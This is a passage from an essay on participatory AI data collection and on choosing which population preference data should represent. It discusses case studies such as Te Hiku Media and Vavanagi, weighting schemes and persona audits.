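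Arnstein's account of consultation applies closely to AI. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds near home, but she pointed out that most of them didn't know what else was on offer. If they had known they could ask for free health insurance, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. Raters who choose among four similar chatbot answers are in much the same position.

Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, because real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the poor are a single bloc. She also noted that officials could hire poor people at any rung, either for their skills or to keep them quiet.

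Her ladder suggests five questions to ask about any data project:

- Who set the agenda? Contributors have the most influence before anyone has chosen the task and the data.
- Could contributors refuse or withdraw? Deleting a recording from a collection doesn't remove what a trained model has already learned from it.
- Did their input change the model? Organisers seldom keep the records needed to answer this. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that would link each contribution to its effects.
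- Who owns the result? In a farming project described in *Participatory AI* (2025), farmers share their data with a start-up but don't own it.
- Who was paid? Pay matters, but it is separate from power, since Karya pays its contributors but lets its clients choose the work.

### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people mainly to make its decisions look legitimate. They point out that billions of web users already take part in machine learning, usually without pay. Anyone who picks out the traffic lights in an online security check may be labelling pictures for a company. The researchers want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay those who agree.

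More fundamentally, Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company can build a truly just product when its profits depend on selling widely. Software is profitable because a company can sell it in new places at little extra cost, but partnerships with communities take time and money in each place. A company may therefore consult one group early on and then sell the product to many others it never consulted. Sloane and colleagues argue this from principle and don't test it, but the added cost of local partnerships is real.

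Birhane, Isaac and colleagues are more hopeful about participation in *Power to the People?* (2022), but they also describe how the powerful can exploit it. In the 1920s, for example, British colonial officials ruled through local chiefs and presented this as local participation in government. Six of the seven researchers worked at Google or DeepMind, so this warning came largely from inside the industry.

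One of their modern examples is Masakhane, whose members voted on meeting agendas and moved freely between roles. Birhane and colleagues warn that because the network shared its data, a company with more computing power could still profit from it more than the speakers did, though they don't document a case. Even a community that runs every stage of a project can therefore lose control of the result.

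They also argue that participation can't replace democratic government. A panel chosen by a company is not accountable to voters, so it shouldn't settle questions that belong to the law.

### How many projects go beyond consultation?

The most detailed count comes from Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. They searched computing conferences for papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods and found 80. Two of the researchers classified each paper by why people took part, what they could influence, who they were and how they contributed.

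| What participants could do | Projects (out of 80) |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Influence the system's scope or purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model itself, such as its inputs or goals | 8 |
| Take part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Decide against using AI | 0 |

Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. By the most important measures, purpose and model, only a tenth of the projects went beyond consulting people about details.

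The zero in the last row is less damning than it looks, because a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have produced a paper about designing an AI system. The search would also have missed community projects that were never presented at a computing conference. On the other hand, these projects described their methods as participatory, and ordinary AI projects probably involve people even less.

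Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on these projects. Many wanted to give participants more power but lacked time, money or their managers' support. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought this was still better than nothing.

A more recent survey, Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026), found more encouraging results, but it included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. Of the 131 projects catalogued, Mushkani classed 39 as community-led and only 6 as public consultation. People took part in defining the problem in 85 (65%). Because of the inclusion rule, and because Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, the catalogue can't show how common such projects are or whether practice has improved since 2023.

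In both surveys, people rarely took part in building the model itself. In Mushkani's catalogue, they helped train the model in 16 projects (12%) and develop it in 9 (7%), even though the entry rules favoured projects that shared power.

Influence can also fade after a project ends. For *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) interviewed five AI researchers who had worked with community groups and non-profits. Three said that partner organisations no longer used the tools built for them. Some researchers had moved to other universities, and some partners had changed how they collected data. Five interviews are too few to establish a rate, but they are a reason to check whether anyone still uses the result a year later.

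### Why general-purpose models are harder to influence

Most of these projects built a tool for a known purpose, such as allocating donations or supporting nurses, but a language model has no single purpose. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue that this creates a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape such a model.

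They give two reasons. The first is that a few companies control the largest models and have little incentive to share decisions. The second is that participation works best when people can draw on what they know, and decisions about a general model go beyond that knowledge. A teacher can say what might go wrong with an AI tutor in her own classroom, but she would find it much harder to say whether a chatbot should put respect ahead of clarity everywhere in the world.

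Contributors can't foresee how their data will be used. Someone who describes a picture of a market for a speech dataset can't know whether the recording will help a clinic, a call centre or a police force, so the consent they give that day covers much less than it seems to.

Small contributions also have little effect. If a community adds 100,000 words to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb, its words make up about one part in 150 million. Repeating them four times in training raises this only to about one part in 40 million. The community then has almost no influence on the model's general behavior, though the model may learn a little of its language.

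The problem is much less severe in later training, where datasets are far smaller. In Collective Constitutional AI, the public's rules reduced a model's measured bias. Suresh and colleagues still class projects of this kind as consultation, because nothing guarantees that the public's input will shape the model. People's input can change a model without giving them any power over it.

They propose moving participation closer to the point of use. A layer of shared data, tools and rules for one field, such as health care, would sit above the general model and be run by bodies like unions or non-profits. Particular applications would sit above that layer, and local people could shape or refuse them. In one example, patient groups pool recordings of different dialects to improve a transcription program, and each clinic then decides with its patients whether to use it. Their examples are hypothetical,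 and a program built this way would still inherit faults from the general model. But moving participation closer to use makes the task manageable, because patients can say what a transcription program must get right.

### Speaking for a whole group

Organisers often avoid recruiting the people affected by asking someone else to speak for them. Delgado and colleagues found teachers standing in for children, actors for patients, and employees of a technology company for whole demographic groups. This practice is similar to using synthetic personas and carries the same risk of caricature.

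A real member of the group is better placed to speak but may face an unfair burden. Suppose a panel includes one hotel cleaner, and hotel cleaners are split 60 to 40 on some question. The panel will hear only one side and may take it for the view of all hotel cleaners. She may also feel obliged to talk about cleaning when she would rather talk about her son's school. *Beyond Good Intentions* (2026) criticises a similar pressure on researchers to put their language or country "on the map", as if visibility would fix underfunding or exploitative contracts.

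Taking part also requires knowledge. Birhane and colleagues use the term "epistemic burden" for the effort of learning enough to question experts or reach a decision. People with more schooling and free time can bear it more easily. The researchers note that projects typically leave out the very worst-off, people who read poorly, and those without time or the right contacts.

Recruitment makes this worse. All five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on personal networks and usually reached communities through organisations. This saves time and builds trust, but it probably favours people who already know someone at a charity or university, so a project in a poor district can end up consulting mainly teachers. Awal relied mostly on academics and activists, and Arnstein described officials who filled board seats with a few hand-picked "worthy" poor.

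Organisers can reduce the problem by recruiting several people with different jobs and levels of schooling, paying them, and asking each about their own life instead of the group's opinion. They should also report disagreements.

### When consultation helps

Arnstein's article includes a case in which consultation worked even though the people consulted had no formal power. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed lessons in how to shop, because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the storekeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit services instead.

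*The Right to AI* (2025) describes a similar result from an algorithm that allocated donations. After people affected by the system helped shape it, more donations went to organisations serving areas with higher poverty, lower incomes and less access to food. This is one of the few participatory projects with a reported benefit for poorer areas, though it measured conditions in those areas rather than the class of individual recipients.

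So the practitioner who defended two hours of participation has a point. Delgado and colleagues reply that a little participation can be worse than none if it takes people's time without benefiting them, or lets an organisation claim support it doesn't have. I think both are right, and which view applies depends on what the organisation claims afterwards. A company that spends two hours with low-income users may well improve its product, but it shouldn't say that low-income people helped govern it.

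### Vavanagi: control on a small budget

About 10,000 people speak Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea's Central Province. Members of a Hula WhatsApp group were discussing the slow work of translating the Bible and wondered whether AI could help. One member, who had a technical background but wasn't a web developer, used AI coding tools to build a website for collecting translations. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes the result.

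An administrator loads English sentences, members translate them into Hula, and four reviewers check the translations. So far, 77 translators have produced 12,124 sentence pairs. They finished the first 2,000 sentences in two weeks and a later batch of 1,500 in three days. The reviewers approved 91% of the translations at the first attempt. The technology cost less than $20.

In Vavanagi's unusual payment scheme, Hula speakers in towns, who tend to have more money but use the language less, contribute 10 to 100 kina each to a prize fund. Translators, mostly in the village, receive 0.10 kina per sentence. At that rate the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina, or a few hundred US dollars. The sum is small, but the money goes from better-off members to those doing the work, and the community set the terms itself.

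Olewale and colleagues also propose a five-level scale of community involvement, based on who started a project, who designed it, who runs it and who controls the data. They place Vavanagi at level 5, the highest. The project does well on agenda and ownership, but the rating is a self-assessment, and the scale doesn't measure who holds power within the community. The reviewers are the administrators of the WhatsApp group, and a single administrator chooses what to translate. The records are stored on Firebase, a Google cloud service, so the community also depends on a large company.

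The main drawback of staying local is the small amount of data. The English sentences have a median length of eight words, so the collection holds roughly 100,000 words of English and a similar amount of Hula. That would be a negligible share of a general corpus, but it is more than Masakhane's translation datasets contained for each language and may be enough to adapt an existing translation model. The community plans to train a translation model but hasn't done so yet, so nobody can say whether members' input has changed a model.

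### Te Hiku Media and the Māori data licence

Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has gone much further. It first asked elders to record phrases, but needed far more speech than they could provide, so it ran a public campaign in 2018. More than 2,500 people signed up and recorded over 300 hours of speech in 10 days, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

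Te Hiku keeps control of its data through a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists the licence's aims, which include building Māori skills and making sure that benefits return to the community the data came from. People who upload recordings to Te Hiku's transcription service likewise remain guardians of those recordings and decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the software. Contributors therefore have a real chance to refuse, which WAXAL's open licence can't give them once the data is public.

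Control also affected the model. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of Te Hiku's speech recogniser that made fewer errors overall but sometimes broke words into nonsense when speakers pronounced "wh" as "h". Speakers in the far north often do this, so that *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*. Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly.

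Te Hiku's language specialists refused to release the model. The engineers suspected that training on 930 extra hours of English had caused it to write "h" whenever the sound occurred. They added about 90 hours of speech from the public campaign, with many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. This fixed the fault and lowered the error rate further. The synthetic speech may account for much of the improvement, so the result doesn't show what the 90 hours achieved alone. The specialists' power to stop the release mattered because a company that looked only at the average error rate would have released the faulty version.

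This control was expensive. Mahelona reports $15 million in funding, and Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes a seven-year, government-funded programme to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools. Few communities could raise that much, and those that depend on grants may lose their independence when the money runs out. A university researcher has not publicly released another Māori voice model while discussing its guardianship with three tribes. IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) reports that a local company has donated only a year of hosting for it.

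The licence also doesn't let outside developers freely download the recordings and add them to a general chatbot, so Māori speakers who use that chatbot may get worse service. Te Hiku accepts this because it doesn't want companies with no connection to the language to shape its future. But the licence can't stop a company from training on other Māori recordings it finds online, and it protects people only if Te Hiku can detect and challenge misuse.

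Neither project reports its contributors' income or education. At Te Hiku, two or three staff specialists judge whether a model is good enough. Vavanagi recruits through WhatsApp, which leaves out Hula speakers without a smartphone. Its translators must also type their answers, though many elders are less used to writing Hula. The organisers plan to let elders record their translations and have younger members write them down.

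## Which population should the data be matched to?

Recruitment quotas, weights and census-based personas all need a target distribution, the mix of groups that the finished data should contain. Developers often adopt one without arguing for it. DemPO's quotas followed the US adult population, although most of its raters lived elsewhere. A company that improves its chatbot by studying users' requests has in effect chosen its users as the target population.

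The word "representative" has several meanings, so calling a dataset representative doesn't settle which population it should match. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) shows that people use the word for a typical example, for a miniature that copies a population's proportions, and for a sample with enough members of every group. Some also use it for equal numbers from each group, or for deliberately including more people from marginalised groups. One of the paper's examples is *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. *Middletown* described the city as being as representative as possible of American life, but left its Black residents out of the results. Many readers still took the book as a portrait of the nation.

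### Six possible targets

A country's residents are the obvious choice because official figures exist and everyone counts once, a principle familiar from elections. But a proportionate sample contains few members of small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have ten people on a panel of 1,000, too few to teach a model much.

The world's population is a natural target for a product sold almost everywhere, but few companies would accept it for a product they sell mainly in rich countries. A proportionate panel of 1,000 people would include about 40 Americans, eight or nine Britons and, on average, less than one New Zealander. Class is also hard to match worldwide, because someone who counts as poor in Norway may have a higher income than a middle-class Indian.

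There is a strong case for matching the data to users, because they live with the model's answers and a company can study them directly. But according to Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026), only 49% of American adults ever use a chatbot, from 66% of those under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over. The published breakdown covers age and race but not income. Among non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, but 55% said that not knowing how to use a chatbot was at least a minor reason. If a product is awkward for people with little schooling, few of them will use it, and matching the data to its users will keep it awkward.

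A fairer target may be everyone the product affects. A program that screens job applications, for example, affects applicants who never see it. Chasalow and Levy note that calls for participation usually refer to an affected population rather than a whole nation. This target works well for a program with one purpose, but a general-purpose chatbot affects nearly everyone to some degree, so the target is again a country's residents or the world's population.

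Giving each group equal weight ensures that the model has enough data on all of them, but the result depends on how the developer draws the groups. With lower, middle and upper classes, the upper class gets a third of the weight. If the developer splits that class into "upper-middle" and "upper", the same people get half.

Giving disadvantaged people extra weight could make up for their absence from other data. Matching the data accurately to the present population can also preserve an injustice. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing census figures on death rates. Campaigners replied that the rates could change, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the figures. The difficulty is deciding how much extra weight to give, and to whom.

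Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, offer a formula for this. They assume that a developer can afford human ratings for only some comparisons and uses an AI model's guesses for the rest. In one of their main settings, the priority of asking person *i* for a rating is roughly proportional to

$$s_i \times w_i \times (U_i + 0.5)^{-6}$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the expected improvement in the data, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is 2 for members of a group the developer has chosen to favour and 1 for everyone else. *U<sub>i</sub>* measures how accurately the data already reflects that person's preferences, with 1 as a perfect score.

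The two kinds of priority can conflict. Suppose a hotel cleaner belongs to the favoured group and has a *U* of 0.9, while a retired dentist doesn't belong to it and has a *U* of 0.7. If *s* is the same for both, the dentist gets about 1.26 times the cleaner's priority, because the model's guesses about the dentist are worse. "Disadvantaged" can therefore mean either poor or badly represented in the data, and a developer has to specify which meaning it is using.

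With human ratings for 20% of the comparisons, the method closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive performance between training on AI guesses alone and training on true preferences. But Ding and colleagues measured this on invented personas with synthetic preferences, and the group they favoured was a random tenth of those personas. The experiment shows that the formula can direct a budget, but it didn't test whether doing so helps poor people.

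### The choice can decide the result

Suppose people compare two answers to a question about debt, and 70% of lower-SES people, 50% of middle-SES people and 30% of upper-SES people prefer answer A. Overall support for A is the average of these figures, weighted by each group's share of the target population.

| Target | Lower / middle / upper SES (%) | Support for answer A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 30 / 50 / 20 | 52 |
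| Users | 15 / 50 / 35 | 46 |
| Equal weight per group | 33 / 33 / 33 | 50 |
| Residents, with lower-SES people counted twice | 46 / 38 / 15 | 56 |
| People affected, such as a debt charity's clients | 60 / 35 / 5 | 61 |

Answer A wins among residents but loses among users, even though each person's preference stays the same. The table doesn't include the world population because these preferences might not hold in other countries.

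How much the choice of population matters depends on how the model handles disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate three aims that researchers often mix up: covering the range of views, following whichever view a user specifies, and giving answers in the same proportions as a population. In the example, a model that must pick one answer changes from A to B when the developer matches the data to users instead of residents. A model that reproduces proportions gives answer A 46% of the time instead of 52%, and a model that explains both answers needs no change.

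### Two official counts of the same country

A developer who decides to match the data to residents still has to choose which count of residents to use. Song and Hong (2026) show the difference this makes in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, which examines NVIDIA's collection of a million Korean personas. They sorted the personas into 204 cells, one for each combination of two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces, and compared the cells with official statistics.

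Their measure was total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the differences between two distributions:

$$\text{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p(c) - q(c)|$$

In the debt example, the shares of residents and users differ by 15 percentage points in the lower group, 0 in the middle and 15 in the upper. Half the sum of these differences is 15 points, so 15% of people in one population would have to change groups to match the other. No group or combination of groups can differ in its share by more than 15 points.

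The personas' TVD was 1.81 points against South Korea's resident register for April 2026 and 0.56 points against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. Song and Hong equate these figures to the margins of error of ordinary surveys with about 2,900 and 30,000 respondents. A million personas therefore matched the current register no more closely than a fairly large opinion poll might.

Both counts are valid, but the register includes Koreans who live abroad, while the census of nationals does not. Both exclude foreign residents. The 2024 census counted 1.93 million foreign residents aged 19 or over, about 4% of adults in the country. When Song and Hong used the census total that includes foreigners, the TVD rose to 1.42 points.

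The date of the population figures matters as much as the definition of the population. Between January 2025 and April 2026 the register moved by 1.60 points, more than twice the personas' distance from it in January 2025. Most of the change was in age. People aged 70 and over rose from 15.2% to 16.3% of adults on the register, while their share of the personas stayed at 15.2%. A developer who compared the personas only with the April register might blame the model for under-representing old people, when the gap more likely comes from the use of older official figures.

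These discrepancies are much smaller than the gap between residents and users. Changing the target can alter an average by at most the TVD multiplied by the difference in support between the most and least supportive groups. In the debt example, that is 15 points times 0.4, or 6 points, which is exactly the difference between 52% and 46%. With the same spread of opinion, a TVD of 1.81 points could change the result by only 0.7 points. This assumes that personas answer as real people in the same cell would, which the experiments on caricature give good reason to doubt.

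The choice of count matters more to the people left out. TVD is little help in assessing the effect on them, because the 204 cells don't record nationality. If foreign residents had the same mix of ages, sexes and home provinces as Koreans, a developer could drop all 1.93 million of them without changing the TVD.

### Poor, elderly, or both

A dataset can match a population on every attribute and still get the combinations wrong. Suppose 20% of a country's people are poor, 20% are elderly, and half of the elderly are poor. If a developer assigns the two attributes independently, the data looks like this:

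| Group | Population (%) | Data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor and elderly | 10 | 4 |
| Poor, not elderly | 10 | 16 |
| Elderly, not poor | 10 | 16 |
| Neither | 70 | 64 |

The data has the right share of poor people and the right share of elderly people, so its TVD is zero on both checks. But across the four combinations of poverty and age, the TVD is 12 points, and six in ten of the poor elderly are missing. A model trained on this data would learn about poverty mainly from younger people, who may worry about wages more than heating bills.

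Song and Hong calculated that Korean personas with exactly the right proportions of each sex, age and province, but no links among the three, would have a total variation distance (TVD) of 5.20 points from the April register. NVIDIA's personas were much closer, with a TVD of 0.73 points after raking matched each attribute exactly.

The personas do worse on attributes closer to class. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, audited the same collection and found that the share of people with bachelor's degrees was 7.1 percentage points too high. According to NVIDIA's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study influence a persona's occupation independently, and Bae tested the effects of this. In a survey of real Korean graduates, the share working as machine operators was 14.8 points higher among engineering graduates than among humanities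 graduates, compared with a difference of 1.0 point among the personas. Female personas were also two to three times as common in male-dominated occupations as women are in official figures, though the size of the error depends on how one classifies the job titles.

A dataset can therefore have the right numbers of engineers and machine operators but lose almost all of the link between schooling and work, which is a large part of what people mean by class.

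Nobody can match every combination of characteristics. Chasalow and Levy recall a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a congress meant to represent all of humanity. Its organisers can't decide whether a Norwegian secretary should represent Norwegian women, secretaries or all beautiful women, and the only perfect congress turns out to be the world itself. A developer has to decide which combinations matter for the product and check those. For a benefits adviser, the combination of age and income would be among the most important.

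### When equal weights predicted better

One recent experiment seems to favour equal weight per group over population shares. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how a country's people would answer a survey question without using any survey answers. Their method picks attributes that seem relevant to the question, always including age and sex and sometimes education, religion or ethnicity. It then lists the combinations and has a language model remove implausible ones. For each remaining group, the model invents a person and several opinions that person might hold. A second model predicts how someone with each opinion would answer, and the method averages the predictions within each group.

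In the last step, Wu and colleagues tried three ways of combining the groups into a national prediction. One weighted each group by its estimated share of the population, another gave every group the same weight, and a third gave smaller groups slightly more. They tested the predictions on 28,763 country-question pairs, using a distance measure where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model predicting the answers | Population weights | Equal weights | More for smaller groups |
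|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weights did best every time, but they lowered the error by only 0.5% to 3%. With population weights, the method kept most of its 13% to 25% advantage over an earlier method on this test.

The results in the third column don't show whether strongly favoring small groups would help or hurt, because the weights are almost equal. Each group's weight is proportional to one minus its population share. With 32 groups, about the average here, a group with 10% of the population gets 2.9% of the weight and a group with 1% gets 3.2%.

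Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the method's tendency to predict larger groups less accurately, which meant that population weights gave more influence to worse predictions. The tendency was weak even in poorer countries, where it was strongest on the full set of questions. The correlation between a group's weight and its error there was only 0.06, and the third of groups with the largest weights had 14% more error than the third with the smallest.

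They also measured each group's error against the whole country's answers rather than the group's own. A group that disagrees with the rest of the country would therefore count as badly predicted even if the method predicted its answers exactly.

Two other explanations are at least as plausible. The population weights are rough because the method multiplies the shares for each attribute as if the attributes were independent, the same mistake that left out the poor elderly above. Equal weights also spread the average over more groups, which smooths out odd predictions.

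Wu and colleagues scored every method on how well it reproduced the answers of a country's people, so their target was national opinion from the start. Equal weighting matched national opinion slightly better, but that doesn't make it fair, and they say that it is not a universal rule of fairness.

Their example from Belgium shows that giving every group equal weight would be an odd way to match a population. The method kept 29 groups there. People aged 65 and over had about 24% of the weight by population but 45% under equal weighting, because they made up 13 of the 29 groups. Equal weighting also gave the smallest group, with less than 0.02% of the population, as much influence as working-age Christian men with degrees, who made up nearly 12%.

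Errors in predictions for individual groups can also cancel out, making the national prediction look accurate. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, in which 80% and 20% of people choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups gets the national figure of 50% right but is wrong by 60 percentage points on each group. Wu and colleagues checked for this by comparing their predictions with survey answers from 79% of the groups. In the version they tested, the average error was 0.267 for groups and 0.211 for countries, so the national predictions were more accurate than the group predictions behind them, but the gap was much smaller than in the imagined case.

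### Do correct answers need a population?

Some questions have a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is asked. If a lender charges £15 to borrow £100 for two weeks, the simple annual rate is 390%. A developer who surveyed the public might find that most people guess far lower and that guesses differ by class, but no weighting of the responses would produce the correct rate.

Defenders of this view can point out that representing an opinion is different from endorsing it. A clinic planning a vaccination campaign may want a model to estimate how many local people distrust vaccines, and why. That estimate should match the local population, but the clinic should still base its leaflet's statements about safety on the medical evidence.

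According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), users sometimes picked answers that contained more errors, although truthfulness was the value they asked for most. Training on the preferences of a perfectly representative group of raters could therefore make a model less accurate, even if those raters told the developer that accuracy mattered most to them.

The main reply comes from standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) summarises the theory in three claims. The first is that what people can know depends on their history and social situation. The second is that a standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people gain by reflecting together on an oppressive situation and resisting it. The third is that the standpoints of marginalised groups can give better access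 to some kinds of knowledge, especially about how those groups are treated.

This means that people may leave out facts they have no reason to notice, not that arithmetic varies by class. The Denver planners knew that storekeepers overcharged poor residents but didn't know that the storekeepers also gave credit, so the planned shopping lessons would have been bad advice even though they rested on a true statement.

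Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore reject the common assumption that disagreement among raters matters only on subjective questions. Experts also disagree about medical records, and a disagreement is at least a reason to be less confident in the label. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept, however, that diversity makes little difference to routine tasks.

*Subjective Isms?* (2024) goes further and argues that much disagreement about abusive language arises because some people have learned from experience to recognise it better than others. It cites a study in which white annotators were far less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. A critic could say that choosing who decides the correct answers determines the result in advance. The evidence also concerns race, so the claim would need to be tested separately for class.

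Standpoint theorists add two limits. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) stresses that the advantage depends on context and can be investigated empirically. It also distinguishes a standpoint from the perspective people have simply by belonging to a group. Being poor makes someone more likely to understand how a benefits office treats claimants but doesn't guarantee that they will, and a welfare lawyer who has never been poor may understand it very well.

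That makes standpoint theory an awkward argument for demographic weights. Suppose 100 raters judge the advice "ring the benefits office and ask for a review". Five of them have tried it and know that nobody answers the phone. The advice will still get a good average rating. Matching the raters to the census won't help, and doubling the weight of every poor rater will help only a little, because most poor raters haven't tried it either. The developer needs to find people who have tried it and ask them to explain.

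The US government once had to choose between these two approaches when collecting crop reports. In 1862, a farming magazine asked readers in each town to pick someone of good judgement to report on local crops, and the new Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. Chasalow and Levy point out that the reporters were useful because they were unlike their neighbours. By the 1920s the reports had become unreliable, partly because neighbours misled the reporters, so farmers began to report only on their own farms. It then mattered whether those farmers were typical, and the department eventually turned to random samples.

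The same distinction applies to a hotel cleaner on a panel. She is an informant if the developer asks her how agencies usually pay cleaners, and her knowledge matters more than whether she is typical. If the developer shows her two answers to a question and asks which she would rather receive, she is an example of the people who might ask that question, so the mix of people on the panel matters.

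### Facts, tastes, language and contested values

The right target population therefore depends on what the data is for. The table shows what follows from three positions: that correct answers come first, that every person should count equally, and that disadvantaged people may know things others miss.

| Kind of question | Correct answers first | Everyone counts once | Disadvantaged people may know more |
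|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Evidence, with no population target | Residents, but only for what people believe | People with direct experience, far above their share |
| Tastes | The individual user | Users, in proportion | Users, with no extra weight |
| Language | Enough data from each way of speaking | Everyone who might use the product, in proportion | Extra data from speakers whom others misunderstand |
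| Contested values | An accurate account of the main views | Residents, or everyone affected | Those affected, with extra weight for the worst off |

On factual questions, the first and third positions are easier to combine than they seem. Statements should be judged true or false on the evidence, and people with experience can point out which ones are missing. Matching the data to the census helps little with either task.

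The case for matching data to a product's users is strongest for matters of taste, such as how long an answer should be. Even then, matching is only a fallback, because a chatbot can ask each person what they want. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating such personalization as a general solution, since predicting one user's preferences well doesn't show that a model represents the disagreements in a population. That matters less for answer length, because few people need it to reflect anyone else's preferences. The developer should still include people who might become users, or the default will suit only those who already like the product.

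The case for weighting every group equally is strongest in language. A speech recogniser either transcribes a speaker correctly or doesn't, and it can learn a second accent without rejecting the first. CLEAR Global's figures on diminishing returns also support collecting more data from the speakers who have the least. A target proportional to population would give a small dialect too little data to be useful.

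Choosing a population is hardest when the question is about contested values. Evidence from cities that capped rents, for example, can show what happened to housing supply, but not how to weigh tenants' interests against landlords'. There is a good reason for a public service's model to reflect the views of the country's residents, who pay for it and can vote. A company has no such mandate for its general chatbot, and setting out the main views seems the better default because the company doesn't have to choose which population to favor.

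That default has been tested very little. Wu and Bodhwani found only four papers that measured whether models cover the range of human views and said whose views they meant. All four treated the population as a whole, and none checked whether the overview included the views of particular subgroups, which matters most here. An account of the rent debate could quote economists, landlords and politicians but leave out what tenants on low incomes think.

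Many questions also belong to more than one kind. "Why do people fall into debt?" is partly factual, but a list of causes that begins with overspending makes a different moral point from one that begins with low wages. A developer who treats the question as purely factual will consult published research, while one who treats it as a matter of values will consult a panel. People who have been in debt could point out what either source leaves out, if the developer asks them.
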